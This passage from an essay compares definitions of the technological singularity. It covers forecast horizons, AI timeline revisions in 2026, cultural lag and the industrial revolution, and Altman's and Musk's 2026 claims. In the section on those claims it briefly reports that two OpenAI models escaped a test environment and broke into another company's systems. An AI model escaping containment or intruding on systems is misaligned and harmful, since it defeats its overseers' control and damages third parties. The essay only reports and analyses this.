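Others relied on competition and selection. Bostrom argued that if many independent agents compete, economic reasoning should predict some of their behaviour however intelligent they are. The programmer Hal Finney compared people with insects. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, yet by avoiding large animals it predicts fairly well the part of human behaviour that matters to it. Hanson added that goldfish don't understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and already know a lot about minds in general. He expected the view ahead to fade gradually into "a fog of possibilities,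 as usual".

Yudkowsky, then a strong enthusiast for the singularity, disagreed. He doubted that evolution or game theory would still apply, because there might not be conflicting goals, scarce resources or even more than one agent. This is a good reply to arguments from competition and selection, which need competitors. It is a much weaker reply to arguments from physical limits, which would constrain one agent as much as many.

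Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" for unknowability, though intuitively he still favoured it. He instead made the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He explained that he had borrowed "singularity" to mean a place where a simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. That meaning leaves room for a new model, which the 1993 wording hardly did. Hanson accepted the milder claim and turned to how fast change would come.

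### A horizon that moves

People who say the future has become unpredictable may mean any of three things. Absolute unpredictability means no method could give useful knowledge of what lies beyond some point. A shrinking horizon means useful forecasts reach fewer years ahead than they used to. Ordinary uncertainty about dates means someone can know roughly what an invention will do without knowing when it will arrive.

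How far ahead a forecaster can predict depends on how fast the world changes. Suppose she can predict three doublings of some technology. If growth is exponential and each doubling takes two years, her prediction horizon is always six years away, so she never reaches it.

In the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half the time left before the finite-time singularity, so three doublings take seven-eighths of it. A forecaster who can see three doublings ahead can therefore see 17.5 years ahead when 20 years are left, but only ten and a half months ahead when one year is left. Her horizon shrinks as the fitted date approaches, but it always covers most of the time left.

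The horizon also depends on who is predicting. Alexander Chislenko, another of Hanson's commentators, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer and has an "ever-elusive position". An engineer with access to a company's unpublished results can predict further ahead on some questions than a well-read outsider. Even if there is a date beyond which prediction fails, it may differ from person to person.

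Better tools could push this point back. The forecasting site Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals' lead had fallen from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26, a lead that could easily be due to chance. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute likewise found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). But matching human forecasters does not let us predict further ahead than they can. These contests also mostly use questions that resolve within weeks or months, so they give little idea of how well AI systems would forecast a decade ahead.

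### The record of AI forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. A Google DeepMind system reached that standard in July 2025.

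Todd (2026) found the same ranking in a broader comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts for the end of 2026, which he made in March 2025 by assuming existing trends would continue, also turned out too low.

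A small collection of famous predictions shows the opposite pattern. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five, and only the prediction of an Olympiad medal had come true on time. The other four were all too early, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and bold predictions are more likely to become famous. The two records are consistent if the people whose predictions made headlines expected too much and most others expected too little.

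Detailed forecasts have also had some value. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. The following February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. That is a respectable result for a forecast less than a year ahead in a fast-moving field, though Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own forecast.

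### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times since. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said they felt "somewhat more confident".

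Less than three months later, the forecasts moved sharply, mainly because METR had assessed Anthropic and found progress running at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's own contribution had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4% chance of such a high figure by November. All of them now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

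Other forecasters also revised their forecasts that month. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had brought its date for superhuman AI forward by about three years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained his reasons in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He was struck that AI had gone from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He argued that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts, but an AI company mainly wants to know which method works, which a system can find out by persistently combining and testing existing ideas.

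| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI replaces the best AI researchers | 50% chance before 2029 | Probably in 2027 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | 2031 | About 2028 |
| Patel | Superintelligence, or AI at least equal to the best experts in every field | At least the better part of a decade away | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |

These revisions are better evidence of earlier error than of a shorter horizon. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next month should move it now, so a consistent forecaster's revisions should not keep going in one direction. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in 2026, and most of the forecasters Todd scored predicted slower progress than occurred. A shared bias like this can in principle be corrected. If the horizon were shrinking, year-ahead forecasts would get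 steadily worse and miss in both directions, so no simple correction would help.

There are also hints that the horizon is shrinking. The AI Futures Project expected too much progress in 2025 and too little in August 2026, when it was forecasting only three months ahead. But METR based its assessment partly on internal data that outsiders had not seen, so some of the speedup had probably happened before the August forecast, and to that extent the forecasters were wrong about the present. To distinguish bias from a shrinking horizon, researchers would need to score one-year forecasts from many successive years, and the detailed records are still too short.

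In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that new data should reduce a forecast's uncertainty on average, but could increase it if the expected date moved later, because the probability would then spread over more years. The November revisions went the other way. They also mostly concern when very capable AI will arrive, so they are little help in judging whether anyone can foresee what it will do.

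Researchers still disagree widely about dates. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil debated them later that month. According to the summary in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Both nevertheless thought the world needed a plan.

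### Planning with poor forecasts

Poor forecasts hinder planning much less than complete unpredictability would. Bostrom noted in 1998 that if nobody could anticipate how present actions would affect the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well.

Some plans need only a rough probability. A precaution that costs a tenth as much as the loss it would prevent is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 10%. If the loss depended only on an intelligence explosion before 2029, Erdil and Kokotajlo could both support the precaution without settling their disagreement.

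Other plans can depend on signs instead of dates. Vinge recommended imagining several scenarios and asking which symptoms would distinguish them. In 1998 he proposed one such symptom, the kind of methods programmers used. If they kept to strictly deterministic methods, he expected growing complexity to defeat them. If they turned to less predictable, biological methods for very large systems, the singularity was probably coming, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in biological terms. Neural networks, which engineers train instead of programming line by line, began to dominate AI research around 2012.

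A warning sign is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. If a safeguard takes 18 months to build and the sign appears six months before the danger, builders who wait for the sign will finish a year too late. The slower work has to start before the sign appears, while forecasts are still poor, and only steps that take less than six months can wait.

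## When change outpaces people's ability to keep up

Whether a safeguard is ready in time depends on how fast the danger approaches and how fast people can build the safeguard. The practical definition of the singularity extends this comparison to technology as a whole, defining the singularity as the point where change happens faster than people can keep up. This definition doesn't require infinite growth or superhuman minds, but it is vague until someone specifies who has to keep up and what keeping up involves.

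### Making the definition exact

In *The Singularity is Dead, Long Live The Singularity* (2016), the blogger Ben Wheatley defined the singularity as the point when progress becomes too fast for an average person to follow. He did not believe in real infinities, or in a runaway process that produces a godlike AI in a finite time. He thought the singularity, by his definition, had already happened. He listed about two dozen developments, including a £4 computer and software updates that added an autopilot to cars bought years earlier, and asked how many people had kept track of them.

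Few had, but it is not clear that this matters. A nurse can live and work well without knowing that astronomers can analyse a distant planet's atmosphere. Wheatley's post also contains a more serious test, which is how fast a person can adapt. He calculated that, at average British pay, someone who needs a week to learn a new job starts £500 behind a machine that can already do it. A month of training widens the gap to £2,200, and a new degree widens it to £80,000, even if the degree is free.

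Suppose a worker chooses a new occupation and trains for it for three years, but machines eventually take over the work. If that happens 20 years after her choice, she will have worked for 17 years. If it happens after six years, she will have worked for three. If it happens after three, she will lose the work as she graduates. Studying harder would not have helped in that case, and she may have been well informed throughout.

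Keeping up can mean at least three things. The first is having a reasonably accurate understanding of what a technology does and whom it affects. The second is adapting skills, rules, institutions and defences in response. The third is deciding in time, while the outcome is still easy to reverse. People can adapt without doing the other two. Most drivers adapted to cars without understanding engines, and a country can adapt well to an outcome it would have rejected if it had chosen earlier.

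Who has to keep up also matters. The average person has never understood most technology and relies on people who do, as patients rely on doctors to follow drug research. This works as long as some experts keep up, but if they fall behind too, there is nobody left to ask. Institutions can fail even when experts keep up. A legislature may be slow even when all its advisers understand the problem, and nobody else can pass the law.

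AI complicates the question by helping people keep up. A lawyer who uses it to summarise new rulings can follow far more of them. If she checks some of the summaries and would notice a serious error, her own understanding has grown. If she couldn't tell a good summary from a bad one, she is trusting the AI rather than keeping up herself. That may be enough for adapting to change, just as it is usually enough for a patient to trust a doctor. It is less satisfactory when people want to stay in charge of a decision, because the summaries will influence what they choose.

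### A legislature with a backlog

In a hypothetical example, a legislature can work on four technology issues at once and takes 18 months to decide each, so it decides about 2.7 a year. At first, issues arrive at that same rate, and the legislature is fully occupied but has no backlog. Then arrivals rise to four a year. The backlog grows by 1.33 issues a year and reaches eight after six years. An issue arriving then waits three years for its turn and another 18 months for a decision.

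| New matters a year | Backlog after six years | Time to decide a matter that arrives then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 1.5 years |
| 3 | 2 | 2.25 years |
| 4 | 8 | 4.5 years |
| 6 | 20 | 9 years |

The legislators in the example work as fast as before and fall behind only because the arrival rate has risen above 2.7 matters a year. Nothing accelerates once the new matters start to arrive, and nothing becomes infinite.

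If the arrival rate grows exponentially, it will eventually cross that threshold. Suppose new matters start at one a year and become 20% more frequent each year. The legislature then keeps up for 5.4 years. Doubling its capacity would gain it only another 3.8 years, which is how long the arrival rate takes to double.

Real legislatures, unlike this one, can drop matters, combine several in one law or leave them to courts and agencies. A short queue that delays one urgent matter can also do far more harm than a long queue of trivial ones. Even without a backlog, a legislature can be too slow. If a technology becomes hard to reverse within a year, a decision that takes 18 months comes too late even if work on it starts on the first day.

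### Ogburn's cultural lag

The sociologist William Ogburn described the underlying problem in 1922. He distinguished material culture, such as factories and machines, from the "adaptive culture" of customs, laws and institutions that people use to manage it. The two depend on each other but change at different speeds. When the machines change first, people live for a time under rules that suited the old machines, a delay Ogburn called cultural lag.

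His main example was compensation for workplace accidents in the United States. When people worked with simple tools, accidents were few, and courts could reasonably ask whose negligence had caused each one. Factories and railways made accidents common. Meanwhile, courts had begun to excuse employers who could show that the worker had accepted the risk, or that the worker's or a colleague's carelessness had contributed to the accident. Workmen's compensation laws eventually replaced most of these lawsuits with almost automatic payments.

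To measure the lag, Ogburn had to date both the adoption of compensation laws and the need for them. Five states had such laws in force at the beginning of 1912 and 42 had them ten years later, so he dated their adoption to about 1915. Dating the need was harder because nobody had counted the accidents. He took the 3.5 million men who worked in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade in 1870 and assumed that one in a thousand died at work each year, roughly the rate in 1913. That gave 3,500 deaths a year, which he considered enough to justify a law. He concluded that the country had needed compensation laws by some time between 1850 and 1870, and that the lag was about half a century. At the same death rate, 300,000 men would have died in these jobs between 1870 and 1910.

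The later date is on record, but the earlier one depends on a judgement about when the law should have changed. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of Ogburn's hypothesis, the idea was popular from the 1920s through the 1950s even though critics had attacked it as subjective. The practical definition is subjective too, because calling an institution late requires saying when it should have acted.

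The compensation case still helps show when most of the delay occurred. Germany had a solution in 1884, so Americans did not have to invent one. Ogburn blamed several obstacles, including that most state legislatures met only every two years and that workers in dangerous jobs needed the law but society as a whole had to pass it. Once the first states had acted, nearly all the others followed within a decade. Most of the half-century therefore passed before the first effective laws, when better knowledge of the problem might not have helped much.

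Ogburn's account of American forests better illustrates why it matters to decide in time. Loggers cut down the forests around the Great Lakes in the decades after the Civil War, and Ogburn thought conservation should have begun then. The conservation movement became important only in about 1904. By then the policy suited the new conditions, but much of the forest it might have saved was gone.

Ogburn expected such lags to pile up if machines kept changing faster and faster, perhaps until people cleared many of them at once in a revolution. His idea is close to the practical definition and came 67 years before Stiegler's story.

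### Toffler's future shock

Ogburn compared parts of society, while the writer Alvin Toffler was more interested in how much change a person can stand. In *Future Shock* (1970), Toffler defined future shock as the distress people suffer when change overloads their bodies and their ability to make decisions. He said he coined the term in 1965, but Ted Gioia, in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, traces it to a 1963 talk by Charles Weingartner and Neil Postman, who used it to mean "social paralysis induced by rapid technological change".

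Toffler claimed there were discoverable "limits to the amount of change that the human organism can absorb". His best evidence came from a scale that the physicians Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe had developed by asking thousands of people how much adjustment different events required. The death of a spouse counted for 100 points, moving house for 20 and a holiday for 13. In 1967, Rahe and a Navy colleague, Ransom Arthur, gave a questionnaire about such events to 3,000 sailors who were about to spend six months at sea. The 10% of sailors with the most change in the previous year had 1.5 to 2 times as much illness on the voyage as the 10% with the least.

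This is evidence that upheaval and illness go together, but it is far too weak to establish Toffler's claim. The questionnaire covered divorces, debts and trouble with superiors, but hardly anything about new technology. Some men may have had more upheaval because they were already unwell or in difficulty. The result also suggests that illness rises with the amount of change, not that people break down beyond a certain limit.

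In *We Have Fewer Inventions to Get Used To* (1986), the AI pioneer John McCarthy challenged another of Toffler's assumptions. He accepted that technology was accelerating but thought that people had less to adapt to than their grandparents. Between 1890 and 1930, Americans got electricity, central heating, indoor plumbing, telephones, cars, films and radio, which changed how they lived, travelled and courted. A nuclear power station is a great technical advance, but a person switching on a light cannot tell whether the electricity came from a nuclear or a coal-fired station. "Indoor toilets have had more social impact than the laser," he wrote. He had made the same argument in an earlier essay, *Future Shock* (1971).

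McCarthy, writing before the web and the smartphone, thought another period of rapid change in daily life might come. His distinction between technological progress and change in people's lives matters more than the dates he gave. Transistor counts and benchmark scores measure what technology can do, but the practical definition requires measuring how much people have to change because of it. A cure for a disease, for example, may be a huge advance that people easily get used to.

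### The pacing problem and Teller's graph

Technology changes faster than the law that governs it, a gap lawyers call the pacing problem. This happens partly because legislators want evidence before they act, and evidence about a new product accumulates only while people are using it. By the time any harm is clear, companies have invested in the product and customers depend on it, so changing course is expensive.

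In Thomas Friedman's *Thank You for Being Late* (2016), Astro Teller, the head of Google's research laboratory X, estimates that society needs ten to fifteen years to understand a new technology and write laws for it, but that the technology may now last only five to seven. A law could therefore be finished years after the technology it covers has disappeared.

As technology changes, a law about a type of harm can last much longer than a law about a particular device, which becomes useless when the device disappears. For example, a duty to compensate injured workers also applies to machines that nobody had invented when legislators created it.

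Teller also drew Friedman a graph with one line for the rate of technological change and another for human adaptation. According to WorkingNation's *Thomas Friedman*, technology has already passed our ability to adapt, and Teller thought we could try to catch up by "learning faster and governing smarter".

Technology journalists were scathing about the graph. Gizmodo's *I Swear to God This Is a Real Graph From Thomas Friedman's Latest Book* (2016), which credited the journalist Matt Taibbi with spotting it, complained that nobody had defined technology, its rate of change or human adaptability. The missing definitions are a serious fault because the crossing of two lines is meaningful only if they measure the same thing in the same units. If one line shows transistors on a chip and the other shows years of schooling, stretching either scale can move the crossing to any date. In the legislature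 example, both rates are in matters per year, so the crossing means something. Teller's two durations are both in years, so they can also be compared, which makes them more useful than his graph.

Gizmodo also doubted that people were adopting technology any faster than before. The share of American households with a television rose from 8% in 1950 to 59% in 1954, and the share with a refrigerator rose from 8% to about 44% during the 1930s. These figures are good evidence that rapid adoption is not new, but weaker evidence that society was keeping up, because the speed at which people buy televisions is a poor guide to how quickly schools or courts can change.

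Friedman partly blamed institutions. In *Thank You for Being Late*, a talk published by the Carnegie Council in 2017, he argued that technology took off around 2007, just before the financial crisis froze the political reform and regulation that should have accompanied it. This overstates the freeze, since the United States rewrote much of its financial regulation in 2010.

### Nobody has ever kept up with everything

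People have felt overwhelmed by technology for a long time. After seeing a huge dynamo in Paris in 1900, the historian Henry Adams described his "historical neck broken by the sudden irruption of forces totally new". The think tank ITIF (2019) uses his story to argue that people in many periods have believed that change had suddenly become unprecedented. If the singularity is the point when people can no longer keep up with everything, it happened before anyone alive today was born.

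This objection defeats Wheatley's first test, along with any argument that relies on how overwhelmed people feel. A less demanding standard avoids it. Societies have never needed every person to follow every change, but they do need someone with enough knowledge and authority to deal with each change that could do serious harm. A society can meet that standard in one decade and miss it in the next, and Adams's feelings in 1900 don't show whether it is being met now.

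### Have societies become better at adapting?

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, thinks that societies have become better at adapting, even relative to the pace of change. Potato blight in the 1840s killed a million people in Ireland and drove another million abroad, together a quarter of the country's population. Crawford doubts that any modern event has had a comparable effect on a developed country. He also compares how long two industrial poisons stayed in use. White phosphorus matches, which destroyed factory workers' jaws, date from 1830, but bans did not become widespread until 1912. Radium paint, which also damaged workers' jaws, came into use around 1914 and had disappeared by 1970 at the latest.

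He gives two reasons for the improvement. Scientists now detect problems earlier, as when they discovered that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and modern communications, transport and manufacturing help people respond faster. If he is right, Teller is wrong to depict human adaptability as nearly fixed, because some of the technology that causes change also helps people cope with it.

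Crawford admits that he chose the examples from memory and that the trend may not continue. The examples are also better evidence that adaptation has sped up than that it has outpaced change. Society took 82 years to deal with phosphorus and at most 56 to deal with radium, so its response became at least about 1.5 times as fast. If technology began to change twice as fast over the same period, responding 1.5 times as fast would still have left society further behind.

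Wealth is another possible explanation for the smaller disasters. Hanson argues that the industrial world now changes faster than even cultural selection can adapt, and that wealth softens the effects. A rich country can survive a failed harvest by importing food, even if its institutions respond no faster than before. Crawford's examples are mostly about public health and institutions, so they offer little evidence about the psychological strain that worried Toffler.

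The disagreement is about whether change has sped up more than people's response to it. A few historical cases cannot settle that, and the answer may differ depending on the kind of response. Science has made detecting a problem much faster, but passing a law still depends on people meeting and agreeing.

### Does adaptation limit adoption?

In *Assimilated Futures*, Hanson argues that this worry is backwards, because society's ability to adapt is one of the main constraints on how fast it adopts new technologies. A hospital that cannot train its staff to use a new system will put off buying it, so the technology in use should never get far beyond what its users can handle. People who regard AI as a normal technology expect slow adoption for similar reasons.

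Hanson quotes the writer Venkatesh Rao, who observed that successful products conceal how much has changed. Airline passengers travel at 500 miles an hour, yet little of what they experience would have been new to ancestors who rode in a fast chariot or a boat. According to the Long Now Foundation, technology is also held back because many people in ageing rich countries are already tired of trying to keep up.

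This brake works well when the people who adopt a technology also suffer its harms, but it fails when the harms fall on others. A reader who commented on Hanson's post gave the example of the atomic bomb, which a government can use without waiting for the norms of war to change. The people it kills had no part in adopting it. Similarly, a fraudster can use AI to steal the savings of a pensioner who has never used it.

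The brake is also weak when harms appear late or when competition forces the decision. Rao himself gave the example of obesity, where food became abundant before people had found out whether they could cope with it. A company that isn't ready for a new technology may still have to adopt it because its rivals have.

Hanson's argument is therefore a good reason to expect that most consumer products will not overwhelm their buyers. It is much less reassuring about weapons, fraud or pollution. Even if 99 out of every 100 dangerous technologies were stopped, a tenfold increase in such inventions would still mean ten times as many in use.

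### Compared with the other four definitions

The practical definition can become true under any kind of growth, but how people fall behind depends on the kind. Suppose technology doubles every d years and a country's laws suit the technology of L years ago. Technology is then 2^(L/d) times as advanced as the laws assume. With a ten-year lag, it is twice as advanced if the doubling time is ten years and 32 times as advanced if it is two. Under steady exponential growth with a fixed lag, this ratio stays the same, so people who are coping now may continue to cope. They fall further behind if the lag lengthens or the doubling time shortens.

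Under hyperbolic growth, people fall behind well before the finite-time singularity. In the simplest case, where each doubling takes half the time left, an institution that needs five years to adjust to a doubling falls behind once fewer than ten years remain. At that point growth is only 10% a year, which some countries have sustained for long periods.

An intelligence explosion would probably leave unaided people behind in all three senses, but people can fall behind without one, as the legislature in the example did. A shorter prediction horizon makes keeping up harder because it leaves less time to prepare. However, people can fall behind even when a change is predictable. By 1900 anyone could have predicted that American factories would injure many more workers, but the law still came late. Conversely, a hospital with spare beds and a flexible staff may cope with an epidemic that nobody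 foresaw.

The practical definition is the most useful of the five for deciding what to do, because it depends on two things people can change: how fast new problems arrive and how fast institutions deal with them. People can also apply it to one institution at a time, without first settling whether AI will become superintelligent.

The drawback of defining the singularity by people's ability to keep up is that the definition gives no single date. In the same year, experts might understand a technology that courts have not adapted to, and hospitals might be coping while schools are not. Anyone who claims that this singularity has arrived has to say who has fallen behind, at what, and by what standard.

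A singularity of this kind can also end, which Vinge and Kurzweil would not have expected. If the legislature in the example doubled its capacity to 5.3 matters a year, it would clear its backlog of eight in another six years, and the singularity would be over.

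## The definitions tested on the industrial revolution and on 2026

If a singularity can end, one may already have ended. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi (2010) identified the singularity with the industrial revolution, or "the long nineteenth century", and said it was over by the end of 1918.

### Shalizi's checklist

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, argued that the industrial revolution was the singularity, an idea he called a "semi-crank pet notion". He listed the features people expect of a singularity and found each one in that period. Technology grew exponentially, but even geniuses could not extrapolate it far ahead. The change disoriented people and transformed how they lived and thought. Old limits of distance and time disappeared, and people embraced a fusion with machines. Markets and bureaucracies were vast, inhuman systems for processing information. They kept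 expanding, and they treated even the people who worked in them as expendable.

The items on Shalizi's list about growth, unpredictability and disorientation match three of the five definitions: steady exponential growth, the prediction horizon and the practical definition. Markets and bureaucracies take the place of superintelligence, although Shalizi conceded that they are not intelligent in the way people are. Nothing on his list requires infinite growth or machines that design better machines.

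In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, the economic historian Brad DeLong (2013) agreed that the great break lies in the past. He wrote that before 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, so historians could treat it as background, but that since about 1750 economic change has driven the rest of history. He did not think the transformation was over, however. He divided it into two stages, 1750–1870 and 1870–2010, and noted that only 10% of the world's people lived in countries with an average income above $20,000.

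Neither of them gave growth rates, wages or dates of laws, which are what the five definitions need.

### Growth from 1760 to 1913

Britain's economy grew slowly during the industrial revolution by modern standards. In *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (1985), Nicholas Crafts estimated that output grew by about 0.7% a year from 1760 to 1780, 1.3% from 1780 to 1801 and 2% from 1801 to 1831. At those rates, the time output took to double fell from a century to 35 years. Because the population was also growing, output per person rose by only about 0.5% a year in the last of these periods.

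After that, British growth stopped accelerating. Angus Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001) puts it at about 2% a year from 1820 to 1870 and 1.9% from 1870 to 1913. Steady exponential growth describes Britain well for most of the nineteenth century, but it leaves out the earlier speed-up, which people call a revolution.

The world as a whole looks more hyperbolic. In Maddison's figures, world output grew by 0.9% a year from 1820 to 1870 and by 2.1% from 1870 to 1913, as other countries industrialised. Between the midpoints of these two periods, output doubled and its growth rate slightly more than doubled, so e was at least 1. With an e of 1 and growth of 2.1% in about 1891, the formula from the section on hyperbolic growth gives infinite output 47 years later, in about 1939. Instead, growth slowed to about 1.9% a year between 1913 and 1950. Two averages cannot show that growth was ever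 hyperbolic, because a single step up in the growth rate would fit them equally well.

Economic growth also gives little support to Shalizi's end date. World output grew 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973, much faster than at any time in the nineteenth century.

### How far ahead people could see

Thomas Malthus was a genius whose extrapolation failed. In 1798 he argued that population growth would always push ordinary incomes back towards subsistence. That had been roughly true for thousands of years, but over the next century Britain's population more than tripled and its income per person more than doubled.

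In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons took the 83.6 million tons of coal that British mines produced in 1861 and projected it forward at 3.5% a year. Anyone can check the resulting figures against actual output.

| Year | Jevons's projection (million tons) | Actual output (million tons) | Projection too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1881 | 166 | 154 | 8% |
| 1911 | 467 | 272 | 72% |
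| 1961 | 2,607 | about 190 | about 14 times |

Jevons included the figure of 2.6 billion tons a year to show that growth in British coal mining would have to slow, not because he expected Britain ever to mine that much. As a test of extrapolation, his table suggests a prediction horizon of a few decades for coal. Long-term extrapolation failed, but forecasts for the next twenty years could still be useful. Coal is only one industry, and it was probably easier to predict than politics or daily life.

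### Wages, factories and sewers

Wages and laws are better tests of whether people kept up. Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009) compared output per worker with wages adjusted for prices. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

| Period | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

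If wages had risen as fast as output per worker from 1780, they would have been 30% higher in 1840 than they were. By 1900 the shortfall had shrunk to 11%. Allen argues that the new machines made capital more valuable and raised profits. Capitalists reinvested much of the profit, and once enough capital had accumulated, wages rose along with productivity. The size of the gap depends on which prices a historian uses, and Gregory Clark's wage series shows larger gains for workers before 1840. On Allen's figures, however, someone who started work in 1780 could have worked a whole career and hardly shared in the gains of the industrial revolution.

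Parliament was also slow. Richard Arkwright founded his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. The first factory law, in 1802, limited apprentices' hours but had little effect because it relied on unpaid local visitors to enforce it. Parliament created a factory inspectorate of four inspectors in 1833, 62 years after Cromford, and limited women and teenagers in textile mills to a ten-hour day in 1847, 76 years after Cromford. As with Ogburn's example of workplace accidents, the length of the lag depends on when the need began. Counting from the 1790s, when mills had become common, would shorten each delay by about twenty years.

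Public-health law was also slow to arrive. *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* (Szreter and Mooney, 1998) estimated that life expectancy at birth in large provincial towns fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s. Cholera reached Britain in 1831. Parliament passed a Public Health Act in 1848, but many towns could avoid using it, and Parliament did not pass a comprehensive law on sewers and water supply until 1875. Ignorance explains part of this delay, because most doctors in 1848 still blamed cholera on bad air. It explains much less of the delay in regulating factories, because people could see without any new science that children were working thirteen hours a day.

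Shalizi has a strong case under the practical definition, because institutions fell decades behind while output was growing by only 1–2% a year. His end date also works much better for this definition than for growth. By 1918, Britain had factory inspection, sewers, old-age pensions and national insurance, and most American states had recently passed the compensation laws that Ogburn studied.

### The declarations of 2026

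On a podcast released on 25 July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its AI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

Reporters disagreed about what Altman meant. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took him to mean that AI could now improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, described the singularity as the point where AI surpasses humans, and contrasted Kurzweil's version, an unmistakable break, with Altman's gradual one.

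That version dates from June 2025, when Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon" and that so far the result was much less weird than it should have been. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims "ChatGPT is already more powerful than any human who has ever lived"* reproduces his post about the essay, in which he added that "the singularity happens bit by bit". Each new ability amazes people and then becomes routine.

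This definition is closest to steady exponential growth and has the same weakness, because it makes no date special. It is therefore hard to reconcile with another remark Altman made on the podcast, "This is the moment." If the singularity happens bit by bit and began before June 2025, nothing in the definition singles out July 2026. To single it out, he would need to name a threshold, such as AI that surpasses people or builds its own successors, and show that AI had crossed it.

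Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and now runs a rival AI business, also said in July that "We are in the Singularity", in reply to a post about recent advances in AI. *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026) quotes two more such statements he made on 22 November. One was about a new version of Tesla's driving software, supposedly 25 times safer. The other was that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived".

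The second statement refers to a threshold, the end point of an intelligence explosion. But the famous proofs show superhuman ability in only part of mathematics, and most of Anthropic's research still needed close human involvement in August. The statement about driving software meets none of the five definitions, because a large improvement in one product doesn't show how fast technology as a whole is changing or whether people are keeping up.

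### The case against Altman

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter rejected Altman's claim in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They said "singularity" has a precise meaning, which they took from Vinge: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control it. This combines two of the five definitions, the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon.

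Riemer and Peter's first argument is that today's AI cannot make itself smarter. Developers fix a model's internal settings when training ends, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. A smarter model needs a new training run, with data that people have selected and thousands of specialised chips. Riemer and Peter accept that AI helps with some of this work, such as generating training data and writing code, but point out that people still start every round.

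The fixed settings matter less than claimed, because in Good's argument each machine designs a better successor, and it can do that without changing itself, just as human engineers can. The point that people start every round is much stronger, because it concerns how much of the design work AI does. In 2026 AI's share of that work was growing quickly but was still far from all of it.

They also argued that there is no single scale of intelligence on which machines could pass us. AI can outperform nearly everyone at drafting a contract and still fail at things any child can do. If so, "AI has surpassed human intelligence" has no clear meaning, which is a different objection from calling it false. Chalmers had already shown how to restate the argument in terms of particular abilities, such as programming and scientific reasoning. In that version, AI could pass people in one ability years before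 another.

Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. OpenAI's models, he said, were pursuing a task that people had given them, and the company could still shut them down. None of the five definitions requires this kind of independence. An intelligence explosion could begin with an AI system designing its successor on a company's instructions.

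### Aaronson's test

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more careful than Altman or Musk about what had begun and where. In September 2026 he wrote that the singularity had already started but was "wildly unevenly distributed" (Aaronson, 2026, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*). He still unloaded the dishwasher, but he didn't expect that anyone would ever again need him to prove a theorem, and he no longer knew what to tell his graduate students about their careers.

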